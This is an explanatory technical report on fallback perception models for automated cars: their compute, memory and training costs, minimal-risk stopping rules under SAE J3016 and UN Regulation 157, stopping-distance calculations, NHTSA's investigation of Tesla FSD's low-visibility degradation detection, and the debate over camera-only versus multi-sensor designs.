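A fallback that a car needs for 0.1% of its driving takes up memory, and often computing time, during the other 99.9%. If the fallback is a path inside a larger network, the extra time can be very small. Park and colleagues measured 270 milliseconds per frame for a baseline with one decoder and 274 for MoME, whose selector sends each query through only one of its three decoders. Running all three on every query took 310. Since two extra decoders added only 40 milliseconds, most of the 270 is probably spent encoding the images and point clouds, which MoME has to do anyway.

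Grace-BEV runs both of its image paths on every frame. Zhang and colleagues report that it raised BEVFusion's running time from 40.76 to 40.81 milliseconds and added 1.2 million parameters to its 40.8 million. The 0.05 millisecond increase is surprisingly small for a second projection of the image features and a new gate, so it needs confirmation. They also report that MoME adds 2.5 million parameters to its baseline and that UniBEV has 31.9 million more than BEVFusion. At four bytes per parameter, the extra parameters take up about 5 MB in Grace-BEV, 10 MB in MoME and 128 MB in UniBEV.

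ASF runs faster when it loses its camera. Paek and Kong measured 13.5 frames per second and 1.6 GB of memory with camera, LiDAR and radar, and 20.5 frames per second and 1.5 GB with only LiDAR and radar. The camera adds about 25 milliseconds per frame, and in the same tests it raised AP by only 0.7 points. ASF compares only patches at the same location. Without that limit, a grid of 3,600 patches would need about 3,600 times as many comparisons.

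### Why times from different papers don't compare

These figures come from different computers, so Grace-BEV's almost sevenfold speed advantage over MoME may not be due to its design alone. Zhang and colleagues used an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and Paek and Kong used an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card. Park and colleagues do not name the chip they used.

Running time also depends on the software and on what else the computer is doing. *RAMS* reports average times under heavy load on the same type of Nvidia board of 127.5 milliseconds with one program for running neural networks and 3.4 milliseconds with another. The software explains only part of this 37-fold difference, because the system mostly ran a smaller model in the faster test. On a laptop processor, a single model took 448 milliseconds when the machine was otherwise idle and could take over 1,500 milliseconds when other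 programs were busy.

*Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of running large models on the small computers in cars and robots, explains that a chip designed for neural networks may not support every operation. The main processor then has to do part of the work while the chip waits. Sensors and processors also share the same memory, so a stream of sensor data can slow the network down.

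The most useful comparison of running time is between two versions of a detector on the same machine. MoME takes 1.5% longer than its baseline, and Grace-BEV takes about 0.1% longer. These percentages could still change on a car's computer if it runs the added operations inefficiently.

### HydraFusion on a car's computer

Malawade and colleagues tested HydraFusion on the Nvidia Drive PX2, a computer built for cars. The figures are for one set of sensor data:

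| Design | Energy (J) | Time (ms) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | 0.95 | 21.6 | 767 |
| Radar or LiDAR alone | 0.95 | 21.9 | 769 |
| Early fusion, two cameras and LiDAR | 1.38 | 31.4 | 694 |
| Early fusion, all four sensors | 1.62 | 36.9 | 750 |
| Late fusion, all four sensors | 3.77 | 84.3 | 1,239 |
| HydraFusion, three branches | 3.28 | 73.0 | 1,080 |
| HydraFusion, five branches | 4.90 | 107.3 | 1,390 |

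The HydraFusion rows are for the gate with an attention layer and assume that it picks the slowest branches. Running three branches meets the limit of 100 milliseconds per frame that Malawade and colleagues cite for safe driving, but running five does not. Memory use rises by 310 MB from three branches to five, which suggests that the memory figures include only the branches that run. To switch without delay, the system would need all seven branches in memory, and the table has no figure for that.

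EcoFusion, the follow-up design, picks the combination of branches with the lowest value of:

(1 − λ) × predicted loss + λ × energy

Suppose one combination has a loss of 0.9 and uses 3.5 joules, while another has a loss of 1.0 and uses 1.5 joules. With λ at 0.01, the first has the lower combined score, 0.926 against 1.005. With λ at 0.05, the second does, 1.025 against 1.030. In tests by Malawade and colleagues, EcoFusion with λ at 0.01 used 1.53 joules and took 35 milliseconds per frame, both about 60% less than late fusion.

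A version of EcoFusion that also stopped unused sensors from measuring used 51% less energy on average than late fusion, sensors included, but 5% more in fog and snow. Choosing branches can therefore extend an electric car's range, but the car still needs a computer and cooling system that can handle the worst conditions.

### Keeping models loaded or loading them on demand

If the fallback is a separate model, the designer can keep it in memory or load it when a sensor fails. *SwapNet* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) measured 2,104 MB of memory available for neural networks on a small self-driving vehicle with 8 GB. The operating system, navigation, maps, video and Nvidia's software used the rest.

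Suppose a robot with that much free memory has a full model of 548 MB and three fallbacks of 236, 207 and 170 MB, the sizes of four networks in the SwapNet tests. They add up to 1,161 MB, so all four appear to fit.

However, Wang and colleagues found that standard software can triple a network's peak memory use on the graphics processor, because it keeps extra copies. The four models would then need 3,483 MB. The full model alone would take 1,644 MB, leaving 460 MB, which is too little for even the smallest fallback, at 510 MB. The robot would have to unload its full model before loading a fallback, and it would have no detector during the switch.

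SwapNet avoids the extra copies, so all four networks would fit, leaving 943 MB for intermediate results. It can also split a network into blocks and load them in turn. Wang and colleagues ran the four networks this way in 843 MB, and each took 26 to 46 milliseconds longer per run than it did with ample memory.

Loading a whole model on demand takes much longer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *On-Demand Multi-Task Sparsity for Efficient Large-Model Deployment on Edge Devices*, tested a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters in a real car. Reloading it took 1.57 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed covers 47 metres. Loading only the blocks that differed between two tasks, such as recognising traffic lights and detecting cars, took 0.10 to 0.24 seconds, or 3 to 7 metres. *DS-Net* (2026) reports that on smaller computers, switching between separately stored versions of a demanding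 vision model can take more than 10 seconds, or over 300 metres at the same speed. Sharing one set of weights between the versions made switching almost instant and cut peak memory from 5,124 MB to about 1,300 MB.

Huang and colleagues shorten the delay further by preparing the blocks for the most likely next task and leaving rarely used ones on disk. This rule would leave the rarely used fallback models on disk, even though the car needs them most urgently when a sensor fails. A designer who uses the rule should therefore keep the fallbacks in memory. Loading the full model on demand once the sensor recovers is safer than loading a fallback that way, because the fallback can keep running in the meantime.

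*RAMS* keeps three sizes of the YOLOv8 detector loaded. Their files total 81 MB, and the system uses up to 250 to 350 MB of memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. A smaller model can use less memory or time but be a poor fallback. In a test on real driving images, the smallest version found 24.2% of pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, compared with 59.0% for the largest.

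A system can also run both models all the time. On the Drive PX2, running early fusion of all four sensors and then a radar-only detector would take about 59 milliseconds, well within the 100-millisecond limit. This would increase the computing time by 59%, but the fallback's detections would be ready as soon as a sensor failed.

### Does robustness cost clean accuracy?

Some changes meant to make detectors robust raised their accuracy with all sensors working, while others lowered it. The scores are mAP on unaltered nuScenes data:

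| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grace-BEV added to BEVFusion (MIT version) | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Grace-BEV added to another BEVFusion version | 68.1 | 69.2 |
| Grace-BEV added to GraphBEV | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| MoME's three decoders with a selector | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| CMT with modality dropout | 69.1 | 70.3 |
| MVX-Net fine-tuned on sensor faults | 61.0 | 59.4 |
| BEVFusion (MIT version) with modality dropout only | 66.9 | 56.1 |
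| Three decoders, keeping the most confident answer | 70.3 | 33.4 |

The two groups differ in whether the network can adapt to the available sensors. Grace-BEV and MoME have a working camera path and a trained selector, and CMT's attention layers can give more weight to whichever features are present. BEVFusion with dropout had to use the same fusion step for every combination of sensors, and the version with three decoders relied on uncalibrated confidence scores.

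Another test by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept Grace-BEV's selector and staged training but tried four other ways of joining the features in place of its gate. Clean scores ranged from 66.8 for simple addition to 68.3 for the original gate, so even the lowest was close to plain BEVFusion's 66.9. The choice mattered more without LiDAR, where scores ranged from 27.1 to 32.8.

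A system can therefore be made robust without losing accuracy on clean data. The evidence that robustness improves clean accuracy is weaker, since the gains are only 0.4 to 1.4 points and may partly come from extra training or parameters. A robust design can also be fast. On clean data, the panoptic segmentation method in *Perception Beyond the Visible* performed about as well as a strong existing method and ran six times as fast.

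### Training, calibration and retesting

Robust designs usually need extra training stages. Park and colleagues trained MoME's encoders and decoders for 20 epochs, then its selector for two more. Grace-BEV was trained for seven epochs on four A100 GPUs, and each detector it is added to needs its own training. Paek and Kong trained ASF's encoders first, then its fusion layers for 11 epochs on a single RTX 3090. They report that CMT needs eight A100s.

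The stages also depend on one another. HydraFusion's learned gate predicts the losses of particular branches, so a team that retrains a branch may have to retrain the gate as well. MoME's selector depends on its encoders in the same way.

Switching thresholds need calibration for each type of hardware. In *RAMS*, which switches models according to how busy the computer is, an idle Raspberry Pi had a load score of about 0.46 and an idle Nvidia board about 0.26. A threshold of 0.45 would allow the largest model on the Nvidia board but never on the Raspberry Pi. *RAMS* therefore takes 60 readings over six seconds while the computer is idle and sets its thresholds a fixed amount above their average. Thresholds for sensor faults take more work, because engineers need recordings of working sensors from many places as well as examples of each fault. They would also have to reset a threshold for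 LiDAR point count after changing to a model with a different number of beams, because the normal count would change.

After an update, engineers have to retest every path that the update could affect. If the paths use completely separate models, engineers only have to retest the path whose model changed. In MoME, all three decoders share weights, so retraining them to improve the camera path could also change the other two.

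The computing time for such a retest is manageable. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 labelled frames, so testing all 64 combinations of sensor conditions would require processing about 384,000 frames. At MoME's speed, that would take one graphics processor about 29 hours. Collecting real recordings of faults, investigating failures and repeating tests on the road would probably take far more time and effort. The papers on MoME, Grace-BEV, ASF and HydraFusion give no figures for that work.

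### The cost of spare sensors

A fallback also needs sensors that keep working when others fail, and these use power all the time. In EcoFusion's test car, the rotating radar used 24 watts, the LiDAR 12 and the stereo camera 1.9. With late fusion, the sensors used about 9.5 of the 13.3 joules per frame, more than twice as much as the computation.

Switching off a spare sensor until the car needs it would save energy but cause a dangerous delay. Malawade and colleagues note that a rotating radar or LiDAR takes several seconds to get back up to speed, so they suggest stopping only the measurements and leaving the motor running. This would cut the radar's power from 24 watts to 2.4, and the LiDAR's from 12 to an estimated 2.4. However, a car that uses these sensors to check one another has to keep them measuring even when the current model doesn't need their data.

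## When no remaining model is good enough

Even a car with several kinds of sensor can run out of useful data. In the heaviest snow that Zhang and colleagues simulated, every detector scored below 3 mAP, so a selector would have no usable model to choose. The car must then slow down enough to stop within the distance it can still perceive, keep out of places and weather it cannot handle, hand control to a person, or stop.

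### Driving-task fallback and the minimal risk condition

The car industry takes its terms for these responses from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. J3016 defines the dynamic driving task as the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking and watching the road, and the operational design domain as the conditions a system is designed for, such as dry motorways by day.

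The dynamic driving task fallback is the response when a failure affects the driving task or the car leaves its operational design domain. A person responsible for the fallback either takes over the driving or brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. An automated system responsible for the fallback brings the car to that condition itself. A fallback model, by contrast, keeps the automated system driving with fewer sensors.

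The level of automation determines who performs the fallback. At level 2, the driver supervises constantly and has to step in without being asked. At level 3, the driver may look away but must respond to a request to take over. At level 4, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help.

A car can also switch off single functions before it has to end the trip. In *Adaptive Error and Sensor Management for Autonomous Vehicles*, Frtunikj, Rupanov and colleagues propose written rules for this. Each sensor, actuator and program has a degradation level from 0 (fully working) to N (no data), and a logical rule lists the levels that a function can tolerate. Automatic braking for pedestrians, one of their examples, needs a camera, a radar, the brakes and the detection software. A designer might require level 0 from all four for the full function, and allow a reduced version when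 the radar has lost one of its network links. If the camera is at level N, neither rule is met and the function switches off. Engineers can inspect such rules line by line, but the levels describe whether data arrive, so a camera that delivers foggy images on time would stay at level 0.

### How detection range limits speed

A car at speed v that reacts to an obstacle after t seconds and then brakes with deceleration a needs this distance to stop:

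d = v × t + v² / (2a)

With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 5 m/s², a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) needs 30 + 90 = 120 metres. Solving for v gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within its detection range d:

v = −a × t + √(a² × t² + 2 × a × d)

| Detection range | 1 s reaction, 5 m/s² | 2 s reaction, 5 m/s² | 1 s reaction, 2.5 m/s² (snow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 108 km/h | 94 km/h | 80 km/h |
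| 60 m | 72 km/h | 59 km/h | 54 km/h |
| 30 m | 47 km/h | 36 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 15 m | 30 km/h | 21 km/h | 23 km/h |

If fog cuts the range from 120 to 60 metres, the safe speed falls from 108 to 72 km/h. A car that carries on at 108 km/h and meets a stationary lorry will travel 30 metres before it starts to brake, and will hit the lorry at about 88 km/h.

Slowing down takes distance too. Braking gently from 108 to 72 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes 5 seconds and 125 metres, and the car is going too fast for what it can perceive the whole way. If it notices the fog earlier, it crosses less of it at an unsafe speed. It also has to consider the traffic behind, since a car doing 47 km/h on a motorway is an obstacle.

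The range in the formula is the distance at which the detector reliably finds an obstacle, which is shorter than the distance of its farthest detection. An mAP score combines results for near and far objects, so nobody can convert the scores of MoME or ASF into a safe speed. Researchers would have to report the share of objects found at each distance for each sensor failure.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

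*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane while the driver may attend to something else. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It first applied only up to 60 km/h, but an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*).

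The regulation counts the failure of a single sensor as a system failure. If a failure affects the system's operation, the sequence is as follows:

1. The system immediately asks the driver to take over.
2. It keeps driving while it waits, more slowly if necessary, and makes the warning more insistent after 4 seconds at most.
3. If the driver has not responded, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the first request. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

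After a severe failure, the system may begin the manoeuvre at once. The loss of one sensor counts as severe only if something else also threatens safe operation.

These times determine the least that the weakest fallback model must be able to do. At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The car may therefore have to follow its lane and avoid other traffic for 19 seconds and more than 500 metres after it signals for help, so a model that is too weak for continued driving can still be essential for stopping.

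The regulation treats fog and glare separately from sensor failures. The manufacturer must design the system to detect conditions that shorten its detection range and to compensate for them, for example by slowing down, handing control to the driver or not switching on. The minimum forward range in good conditions rises from 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h to 150 metres for 130 km/h. The second figure is close to the 148 metres that the stopping formula gives for a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² from that speed.

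A different rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers systems that the driver must supervise. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. These vehicles may have no driver to take over, so they must be able to stop by themselves.

Stopping can also be dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two fatal US crashes in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so it isn't known whether the cameras played any part. The crashes still show why stopping in a traffic lane is a poor minimal risk condition if the car could have reached the hard shoulder.

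### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a partial automation system, steers, brakes and navigates on most roads, but the driver has to supervise it. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, FSD perceives the road only through cameras. In glare, fog or dust, the fallback is therefore the driver, who may not realise that the cameras are failing unless the car warns them.

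Tesla's cars used cameras and radar until mid-2021, when the company began to move to cameras alone. It then developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer capture the road well enough. Tesla sent the system to cars as a software update.

On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, summarised in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The agency had four reports of crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one crash the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved an injury. The evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

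On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*). By then the case covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). Investigators are also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

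The alleged defect had also become more specific, changing from a failure in 2024 to react appropriately to reduced visibility into a failure in 2026 of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, where the system again failed to detect the impairment or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

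Tesla began developing an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash. Tesla's analysis suggests that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version, although in March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't show how often the detector fails, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many times it worked or how far the cars drove in fog and glare. Tesla also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

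### The time intervals in the July 2026 letter

On July 2, 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 detailed requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). For each reduced-visibility condition in which FSD hands control to the driver, and for each level of severity, it wants to know:

- the time from when the fog, dust or glare first comes into view until the system recognises it
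- the time from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
- the time from the first detection until any alert to the driver
- the time from the alert until the system disengages
- any braking, slowing or steering at or before disengagement.

The first and third intervals together give the time until the warning. Suppose a car at 108 km/h drives into low sun, and its cameras cannot detect a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 90 metres, so the driver must start braking within 110 metres, or 3.7 seconds. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, the system has 1.2 seconds to recognise the glare and sound the alert. A detector that averages its readings over ten seconds, like the one Mukherjee and colleagues tested in smoke, would be far too slow here, however accurate it was.

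The fourth interval determines whether the car still helps while the driver gets ready. Under Regulation 157, which does not apply to FSD, an unresponsive driver has at least 10 seconds unless the failure is severe. If a system disengages as soon as it alerts the driver, the driver has to start steering while working out what is wrong.

NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and the maximum distances at which it detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances are inputs to the stopping formula. The agency also wants, for two versions of the detector, the counts of true alarms, false alarms, correct detections and missed detections, and the thresholds Tesla used.

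Several of NHTSA's requests concern the tradeoff between missed warnings and false ones. A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks why. Drivers may ignore a chime if they hear it too often without need, but they can easily miss a silent yellow message when they are looking elsewhere. NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether this affected how many real hazards the system detected.

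A warning also works less well on a driver who does not expect to need it. In the letter, NHTSA lists Tesla's public statements about FSD, including a claim that it can drive in whiteout conditions and a post by chief executive Elon Musk that it can operate in all conditions. NHTSA asks whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more automation than FSD has.

### Tesla's position and later developments

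Tesla says on its website that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. This implies that a driver who is watching the road should notice fog or glare without an alert. But low sun may blind a camera while the driver still sees the road well enough, and the driver then gets no warning that the car has stopped detecting the vehicle ahead.

In an April 2025 earnings call, which NHTSA cites in the document that closed the preliminary evaluation, Tesla also described "direct photon-counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation from glare. The agency has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have photon counting. Even if the claim is correct, photon counting cannot recover light that thick fog or dust has blocked.

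Tesla had until August 12, 2026 to answer. By early December, no answer was public, and there was no news of a recall or of the investigation ending. In November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early-access users. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* reports the company's claim of a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers. Tesla gave no baseline for that figure, which is not specific to poor visibility.

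On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. They have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A passenger therefore cannot be the fallback, so the vehicle itself has to detect that its cameras are failing and reach a minimal risk condition. The NHTSA document does not mention visibility; it concerns a separate inquiry that the agency opened into how Tesla certified the vehicle under federal safety standards.

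### Waymo's account of bad weather

Waymo's driverless taxis combine cameras, radar and LiDAR, which the company calls complementary and especially helpful in bad weather in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). An automated cleaning system with heating elements keeps the sensors clear so that a car does not have to pull over. This addresses the kind of ice and snow build-up that blocked the sensors on the K-Radar test car, which switching models cannot remove.

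Waymo says its software also distinguishes snow, slush, ice and clear road, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. In the stopping formula, the car lowers v because a has fallen. The cars share their weather measurements with the rest of the fleet in the city, and Waymo uses local conditions to set guidelines for when they operate. The company can therefore restrict the operational design domain before a car meets weather it cannot handle.

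Waymo, describing its own product, says which measures it uses but not how well each one works. It reports tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow, along with tests on closed courses and in simulation, but gives no figures for how well a car perceives the road after losing a sensor or how often weather forces a car to stop.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk arguing for cameras alone on the grounds that radar lowered the combined system's signal-to-noise ratio and that people drive with their eyes. Research on sensor fusion supports the first point, since one bad measurement given too much weight can spoil the combined estimate. A car with only cameras has no conflicts between camera and radar readings to resolve. It also costs less to build and uses less power.

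The comparison with human eyes is weaker. It suggests vision can be enough for driving in ordinary conditions, and the camera-only results from real rain in nuScenes support this. But people also crash in fog and glare, and careful drivers slow down, so a car that follows their example has to detect when its cameras cannot see.

Critics reply that Tesla lacks the sensors for full self-driving. Fortune (2024) notes that nearly all other companies developing autonomous vehicles add radar and laser sensors to see better in the dark or in poor visibility. Radar works better than cameras in fog, dust and snow, and a second kind of sensor also provides a cross-check on the cameras. A camera-only system has to judge the quality of its images from the images alone, and Tesla's detector failed at this task, according to NHTSA.

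Adding a sensor does not guarantee a better fallback. Some camera-LiDAR detectors, for example, failed completely without LiDAR. Conventional radar can confuse a stationary lorry with a bridge, so it might not have prevented every crash in the investigation. NHTSA considers an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras, but its contents are not public, and the title alone does not show what the tests found.

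Part of the dispute is about how often a car may slow down or stop because it lacks usable sensor data. In principle, a camera-only car can be as safe as any other if it reliably detects when its cameras can't see well enough and then slows down or stops, though it would do so more often than a car with working radar. No public data compare the crash rates of the two designs in the same fog, so we don't know whether the camera-only design is as safe in a supervised car. A better detector and a louder alert might correct the alleged defect without any new sensor.

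The case for several sensors is stronger when there is no driver. A driverless car that loses its cameras on a motorway still has to follow its lane, avoid traffic and find a safe place to stop. If it has only cameras, it must do this with the sensors that have just failed.
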